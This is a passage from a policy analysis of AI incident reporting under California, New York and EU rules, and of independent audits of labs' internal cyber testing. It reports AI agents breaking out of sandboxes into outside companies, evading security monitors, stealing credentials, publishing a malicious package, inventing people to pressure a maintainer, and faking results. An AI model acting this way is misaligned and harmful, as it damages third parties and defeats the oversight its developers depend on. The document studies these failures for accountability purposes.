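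| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding, or from facts that support a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidentiality rules bind the officials |
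| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In both states, the penalties and the duties on internal use apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

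The summaries of internal risk are due every three months by default. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York the state office has to agree to it. A developer can start using a model internally and announce it before the next summary is due. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If summaries are due every 13 weeks, a six-week period that starts at random has a 6/13 chance, or about 46%, of including a due date.

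The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. The 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has happened or learns enough to believe that one has, so it can't gain time by putting off a formal decision. But a developer that isn't looking for incidents may not learn enough to start the 72 hours.

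The maximum fines in both states are tiny for a company the size of OpenAI. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators reduced California's maximum from $10 million before the bill passed, and changed it so that some kinds of incident must be reported only if they cause actual harm. Neither state's law requires a developer to tell victims about an incident.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

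California and New York define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It is any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's files without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.

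A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model is one of the listed ways this could happen.

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports that anyone was hurt, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception might apply. Independent reviews by METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Evading a check is not always deception, and a court might want evidence that the agents had misled OpenAI. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, since the test was designed to elicit exploits against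 practice software, not attacks on OpenAI's own controls. Whether the agents showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, but OpenAI itself called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

A cautious lawyer would have filed a report. If the reporting period began on 20 July, California's deadline was 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July had its law been in force. This assumes the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which outsiders usually can't check. They also can't tell from public records whether OpenAI filed.

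If the takeover of OpenAI's internal service in early July had counted as an incident, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have passed on 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't have counted, because no outsider had suffered serious harm and the increase in catastrophic risk was less obvious. A report to the state would not have stopped the tests by itself, but having to write one might have alerted senior staff to the problem.

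The EU's definition of a "serious incident" fits the case much better. It does not require a death, and it includes major cybersecurity breaches such as cyberattacks, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. Such a breach must be reported within five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, so the deadline would have been 25 July.

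It is unclear whether the duty covered the research model. The Next Web points out that the duty applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and the research model, which did most of the damage, was never for sale. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in July, also ran code on a Hugging Face server. If the duty extends to a test version of a released model, OpenAI probably had to report Sol's part, and it could hardly have done so without mentioning the research model. The European Commission couldn't enforce the duty at the time, because its powers began only on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

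### Whether the Mythos 5 case was reportable

Anthropic considers the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package the most worrying of its four. It was almost certainly not reportable under the two state laws. There are no reports of injury or large losses, and the deception clause doesn't apply because Anthropic found that its models never tried to hide evidence or evade oversight in these incidents.

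In AISI's test, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer. This was about as clear a case of deception as any that summer, but it falls outside the clause, which covers only deception of the developer.

It is less clear whether the EU code required a report in the package case. The model stole a security company's credentials and entered its database. That is a cyberattack, but it is unclear whether damage to one company makes it a *serious* breach. It is also unclear whether a model offered only by invitation was on the EU market, which may depend on where the invited customers were. If a report was required, it was due by 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account.

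On this reading, a laboratory's model can break into several companies without the laboratory having to report it in California or New York. A better voluntary norm would require a report whenever a laboratory's model accesses someone else's system without permission, regardless of the damage. This would have covered every case in the timetable, and there were so few that reporting them all would have added little paperwork.

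### Internal-use risk reports

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed a single format for reporting on internal use that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, recommends that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report should describe the safeguards and the remaining risks, and argue that internal use of the model is safe. It can generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. The developer would mostly report indicators of the threat from insiders, such as employees who might misuse the model, to regulators in confidence.

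Requiring a report for each new model, rather than at fixed intervals, would cover models that a developer starts and stops using between two summaries. It would also fix a weakness in the state laws, which require a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk. A developer that has made no new assessment has nothing new to summarise, although it must still follow its own published plan.

The proposal is harder to apply to a model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which only a few OpenAI staff used, for research. A laboratory may have many such prototypes, and their capabilities can change during training. For offensive cyber work, the trigger should be the first run with reduced safeguards, because the danger to outsiders doesn't depend on how many employees have access.

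### What system cards reveal

When a laboratory releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and risks. SB 53 requires a report summarising the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them, and the system card can serve as that report. The law doesn't require the laboratory to disclose how long it used the model before release or on whose systems. It also doesn't require a report for a model that is never released.

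Giving a model to a testing firm for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the law, so Irregular's tests triggered no public report. Letting dozens of companies use Mythos Preview to search their own software looks more like deployment, though a laboratory could argue that early partners were mainly evaluating the model.

A system card also can't mention an incident that the laboratory hasn't found. Anthropic had described milder forms of recklessness in earlier cards, but its checks before releasing Mythos 5 found no sign of anything so severe. It is now setting up a regular process, separate from system cards, for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. This partly meets a request that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made in July for more visibility into "how AI companies are using their own AI internally" (quoted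 in Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*).

### What to hold back, and for how long

A laboratory has good reason to keep its targets secret before it starts searching for flaws, because naming a program would show attackers where to look. It has much less reason to hide that it is using an unreleased model to search widely used software. It could tell the regulator the model's name, the purpose of the search and the start date without revealing any flaws.

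During an incident, the laboratory has to protect the victim and anyone else who uses the same vulnerable software. OpenAI handled this fairly well. Its first statement on Hugging Face admitted responsibility but did not name the outside software through which the models had reached the internet. OpenAI named the software a week later, and the supplier confirmed that it had fixed the flaw.

The argument afterwards is mostly about publishing full records of what the agents did. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish them, including what engineers had asked for. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wanted a transcript to see whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking. A company's own summary can't settle such questions, and Anthropic's change of mind shows that an early summary can mislead. But a raw record may contain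 the victim's passwords and a working attack that others could copy. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript with light redactions, and said in July that it could not yet release the others without exposing the organisations concerned.

Each victim should get the complete record of what happened on its own systems, and regulators and outside investigators should get everything in confidence. The public can have a redacted version once fixes for the flaws are available. The laboratory should set a date for that version at the start and ask the regulator for an extension if it needs more time. It could also publish a hash commitment, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws. This is a digital fingerprint of the original that lets readers confirm later that nobody rewrote it.

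Confidential reports help only if someone acts on them. From 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, and New York must do the same from 2028. Few companies are large enough to train frontier models, so the summaries will either contain very little detail or let readers guess who was involved. New York's office could use its existing power to write rules that require more publication, including of information after an incident.

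Fear of lawsuits also discourages candour. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents. According to the law firm act legal, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm doubts this will always hold in practice. American states could adopt a similar rule for prompt reports. The rule should still let victims use the facts in court, because otherwise companies could escape responsibility by reporting.

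The EU requires a full incident report to cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). This much reporting suits a serious break-in but is far too much for routine work.

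### A short disclosure record

One page would be enough for planned work. The proposed fields are below, and the right-hand column applies them to Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview in early 2026. "Unknown" means the answer isn't clear from the public accounts of the search described earlier. Anthropic may have answered some of these questions elsewhere, for example in the model's system card.

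| Field | Mythos Preview's vulnerability search |
|---|---|
| Model and status | Claude Mythos Preview, unreleased |
| Dates | About a month of work before 7 April 2026; exact start unknown |
| Purpose | To measure the model's ability and get flaws fixed |
| Who did the work | A small team of Anthropic researchers |
| Who approved it | Unknown |
| Systems | Copies of open-source programs in isolated containers; closed-source programs offline |
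| Permission | Open-source licences; bug bounty rules for closed-source programs |
| Safeguards and live monitoring | Unknown |
| Actions outside the scope | No break-in as severe as the four Anthropic reported; smaller departures unknown |
| Findings | Zero-days in every major operating system and browser; total from this search unknown |
| Reports and fixes | 5,087 flaws reported and 629 known to have a patch by 2 November, including those found by other Anthropic models |
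| Exploits kept, and deletion date | Unknown |
| Regulators told | Anthropic discussed the model's abilities with US officials; any filing in California unknown |
| Next update | Unknown |

The entry on actions outside the scope relies on Anthropic's later, wider scan of its records. The scan covered all records from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. An AI model did most of the reading, so the entry is good evidence but not proof.

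The most important things outsiders still don't know are who approved the search and what happened to the exploits. Neither answer would help an attacker, so Anthropic could publish both now. The names of unpatched programs would go in a confidential annex for the regulator. A laboratory could fill in the first eight fields before a search begins and update the rest every three months, when it must already send California a summary of its internal risks.

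## Auditing the use of unreleased models

A laboratory that fills in a disclosure record is vouching for its own conduct. It holds the evidence behind every entry and benefits if the record shows no problems, so regulators and victims have good reason to want someone else to check. Here, an audit means a check of that evidence by someone independent of the team that did the work, and preferably of the company.

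### What an auditor has to establish

The auditor needs to find out which models ran, what they attacked, who gave permission, what left the sandbox, and whether the records are complete. Even identifying which models ran can be difficult, because a laboratory may have many versions of a model in training at once. OpenAI at first misdescribed the main model in the Hugging Face break-in.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
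|---|---|---|
| Approvals and contracts | Who agreed to the run, and on what terms | They describe the plan, and someone can write them afterwards |
| Computing records | Which models ran, when, and on which machines | They show that a machine was busy, but not what the model did with it |
| Network logs | Which outside addresses a run contacted | Encryption hides the content, and a connection nobody knew about may have no log |
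| Transcripts | The model's actions and written reasoning | They can be millions of words long, and the written reasoning may not be the real reason for an action |
| Staff interviews | Why people chose the settings, and what they noticed | People forget, and some fear for their jobs or worry about lawsuits |

A model that takes over a machine may be able to change any log stored there. The laboratory should therefore keep its network logs on separate equipment that the model can't reach. An October article summarised on METR's *Updates* page similarly recommends that companies treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

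The auditor can check for missing records by comparing records from different systems. Suppose the computing records show 500 runs of an unreleased model in one week, but the laboratory hands over only 480 transcripts. The other 20 runs may have crashed at the start, or someone may have left out their transcripts. A run that appears in the network logs but has no approval is more worrying. The comparison only works if the systems are independent. If the laboratory compiled its list of runs from the transcripts, the two would match even if transcripts were missing.

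There are some facts that no audit can establish. For example, an auditor can confirm that the laboratory has deleted an exploit from its store and see who opened the file beforehand, but can't prove that none of those people kept a copy.

Auditors can also test a laboratory's controls directly, as METR did with the internal systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses in both. Auditors can use such tests to judge how far to trust the absence of alarms, but not to establish what happened in an earlier run.

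### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside investigation so far is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, who was under contract to METR, works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August to look at more data, for six days in all.

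The day before reaching its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of how such investigations should work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI they could do neither, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model, even for its own researchers, and how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope.

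OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators did not assess the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. Events in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were also out of scope.

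The investigation did well on one item on the auditor's list, identifying which models ran. About 95% of the agents were copies of the internal research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, though the investigators couldn't rule out a small contribution from other models. The investigation was not meant to establish everything that left the sandbox, and the investigators did not examine whether the agents had used the same communication channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, which is one of the first things a regulator would ask.

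The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though some of the records were unreliable.

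Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them, although they saw no specific instance of this. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

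A future auditor could reduce this problem by having a second model from another developer analyse the same records, then reading the passages where the two disagree. OpenAI would understandably refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but the auditor could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also revised the emphasis and tone of some passages after hearing from the company. OpenAI published its own report, but the investigators did not see it beforehand or check its claims, so their work shouldn't be read as an endorsement of it.

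### Eight weeks at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its incidents, on terms that look considerably better.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
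| Results | Published on 26 August | None listed on METR's website in early December |

The wider period is especially valuable, because it lets METR look for a pattern, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do.

On 5 December, METR's home page included the OpenAI investigation but nothing on Anthropic's incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in November. The work may have started later, or the two sides may have extended it. A delay isn't a bad sign in itself, since the investigators at OpenAI had to revise their findings substantially each time they received more data. But until METR reports what access it got, Anthropic deserves credit only for promising good access.

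Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic had by then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers get Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk-assessment teams. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, practices and incidents. Anthropic can't veto them and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally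 privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This is a clear improvement on the terms described in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). For that review, METR worked only from a report that Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

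Redactions were a much bigger problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier.

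Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted version because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

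That reason has some force for research methods, but little for an audit of offensive cyber work. A competitor can't build a better model by learning who approved a run, how many outside systems it reached or when the laboratory told the victims. Unpatched flaws do need to stay secret, but only until users have had time to install a fix.

### Investigations by invitation

Critics object more to the conditions under which METR works than to its findings. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would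 probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the OpenAI incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They add that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts.

Wijk and colleagues say they took no payment from OpenAI, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the investigation. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions on the questions in scope.

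That is an unusually candid admission, and it largely supports the critics' point, because investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to go easy on the company. There is little sign that this distorted the main findings, which are embarrassing for OpenAI. For example, the investigators report that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. The pressure is more likely to have affected tone and emphasis. The choice of questions is a separate problem, since even investigators with no concern about being invited back could not have examined the safeguards or the repairs.

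Staffing is the easiest of SE Gyges's three complaints to address. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it can hire. Social ties will be harder to avoid while so few people understand these systems, although METR could keep anyone with a close personal connection off a case. METR can't solve the problem of revocable authority, because only a law, or a contract that penalizes early termination, would stop a laboratory from ending an investigation it disliked.

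### How many runs to read

An auditor with full access still has to decide which records to read. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs, six of which contained a break-in. Suppose an auditor had drawn runs at random from the same collection and could recognise every break-in perfectly. If the auditor reads a share *f* of the runs, the chance of missing any particular break-in is 1 − *f*, and the chance of missing all six is very nearly (1 − *f*)⁶. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

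1 − (1 − *f*)⁶.

A sample of 1,000 runs is about 0.71% of the roughly 140,000 total, so the chance that it includes at least one of the six runs is 1 − 0.9929⁶, or about 4%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read a fraction *f* of the runs such that (1 − *f*)⁶ = 0.05. That makes *f* about 0.393, or about 55,000 runs. At an hour each, reading them would take 30 people a year.

Even then the auditor would probably not have the whole story. Four of the six runs belonged to the Opus 4.7 incident, and the other two were separate incidents. To find all three incidents, the sample must include both single runs and at least one of the four:

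*f* × *f* × (1 − (1 − *f*)⁴) = 0.393 × 0.393 × 0.864, or about 13%.

Finding no break-ins in a small sample is also weak evidence that none occurred. If 1,000 randomly chosen runs contain no break-in, then by the rule of three, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A collection of 141,006 runs could still contain more than 400 break-ins.

It was also generous to assume that the auditor would recognise every break-in in the runs it read. If it noticed only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in 55,000 runs would fall from 95% to about 73%. Break-ins can be hard to recognise because a model attacking a real company may describe the attack throughout as part of the exercise.

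Auditors can find problems much more efficiently by searching runs for signs of trouble than by sampling runs at random. Most sandboxed runs should not contact anything outside the sandbox, so software can check every network log and flag the few runs that did. In Anthropic's later, wider scan, this kind of filter left only about 2% of the transcripts for a model to review.

But a search finds only what its designers thought to look for, in the records they thought to include. Anthropic's first review, for example, missed the transcripts that included the January break-in. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts for the outside investigators by searching for signs of intrusion steps it already knew about. A simpler search for any agent that had used the main communication channel found 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

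The best approach is for the auditor to search all the records for known signs of trouble, then read a random sample of the runs the search did not flag. If the sample contains a break-in, the auditor needs to redesign the search and run it again. The auditor should also sample some kinds of run more heavily, such as the first runs of a new model, runs with monitoring switched off, and runs on tasks that turned out to be impossible.

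### Who could do the auditing

An evaluator chosen by the laboratory can start quickly and is likely to understand the technology. OpenAI had three outsiders on its premises nine days after it linked its agents to the attack. A new public body would struggle to match that speed. But the laboratory can also choose the dates, limit the questions, or decline to invite anyone.

A government institute has less reason to worry about whether a laboratory will invite it back, and can more easily receive classified information. Britain's AISI already tests unreleased models and has the necessary expertise. But it is an awkward choice to audit offensive testing, because it runs such tests itself and one of them went wrong in July. AISI could still examine other kinds of risk, or another country's institute could review the cyber work.

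The US Congress is considering a stronger version of this idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and has one Republican backer. Anthropic compares METR's new access to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the draft better, because bank examiners get their authority from the law and banks can't remove them.

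Resident evaluators could see internal cyber tests as they happened, months before a release, if the final text entitled them to. A right to examine models before launch might not cover a prototype that nobody intends to launch, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Lawmakers could avoid this gap by giving the evaluators access to every run with reduced safeguards, whatever the model's status. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the summer's break-ins well. Even if Congress passed the draft, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

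Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Because the audits are annual, they don't have to wait for a model's launch, but they may not cover offensive work. If auditors check a developer against its own published safety framework, they will examine its internal use of models in cyber operations only if the framework addresses that use, so a developer that commits to less would face a narrower audit.

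The audit may also come too late. An audit in December could cover a run from the previous January, and by then the laboratory may have retired the model and the engineers may have left. The audit would be far more useful if laboratories had to keep approvals, network logs and transcripts from offensive runs for at least two years. California's legislature has also advanced SB 813, a bill that would set up a framework for independent verification organisations, or IVOs (CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*).

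A well-known problem with annual audits by private firms is that the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. A state that licenses AI auditors could do the same, or could assign an auditor to each laboratory and charge the laboratory for the work. A firm whose main customers were a few laboratories would struggle to meet Anthropic's own standard that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

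The experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body with its own investigators and the power to compel documents and testimony and bring in outside specialists such as METR. The closest precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The companies involved help it gather facts but take no part in its analysis, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The same protection would make it easier for laboratory staff to speak openly, and victims could still use the underlying evidence to prove their case.

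A crash investigator, however, can only investigate incidents it knows about. It would have been the right body for the Hugging Face case, but nobody would have called it about Anthropic's January break-in, which went undiscovered for months. Routine audits are needed to find cases like that. The investigator would also need a threshold for taking cases. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, and one team spending eight weeks on each would need nearly seven years to investigate them all.

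Auditors of offensive runs will become targets because they may see unpatched flaws and working exploits. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors should therefore read the most dangerous material on the laboratory's premises and take away only notes that someone has checked for technical details.

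Until the law gives someone the power to compel an audit, laboratories can fix the worst problems through their contracts with evaluators. The evaluator should choose the period to examine and the questions to investigate, including whether the safeguards worked and who else was affected. It should get a list of model runs from the computing records as well as the transcripts the laboratory thinks relevant. If the laboratory ends the investigation early, the evaluator should be free to say so publicly and to list the questions still open.
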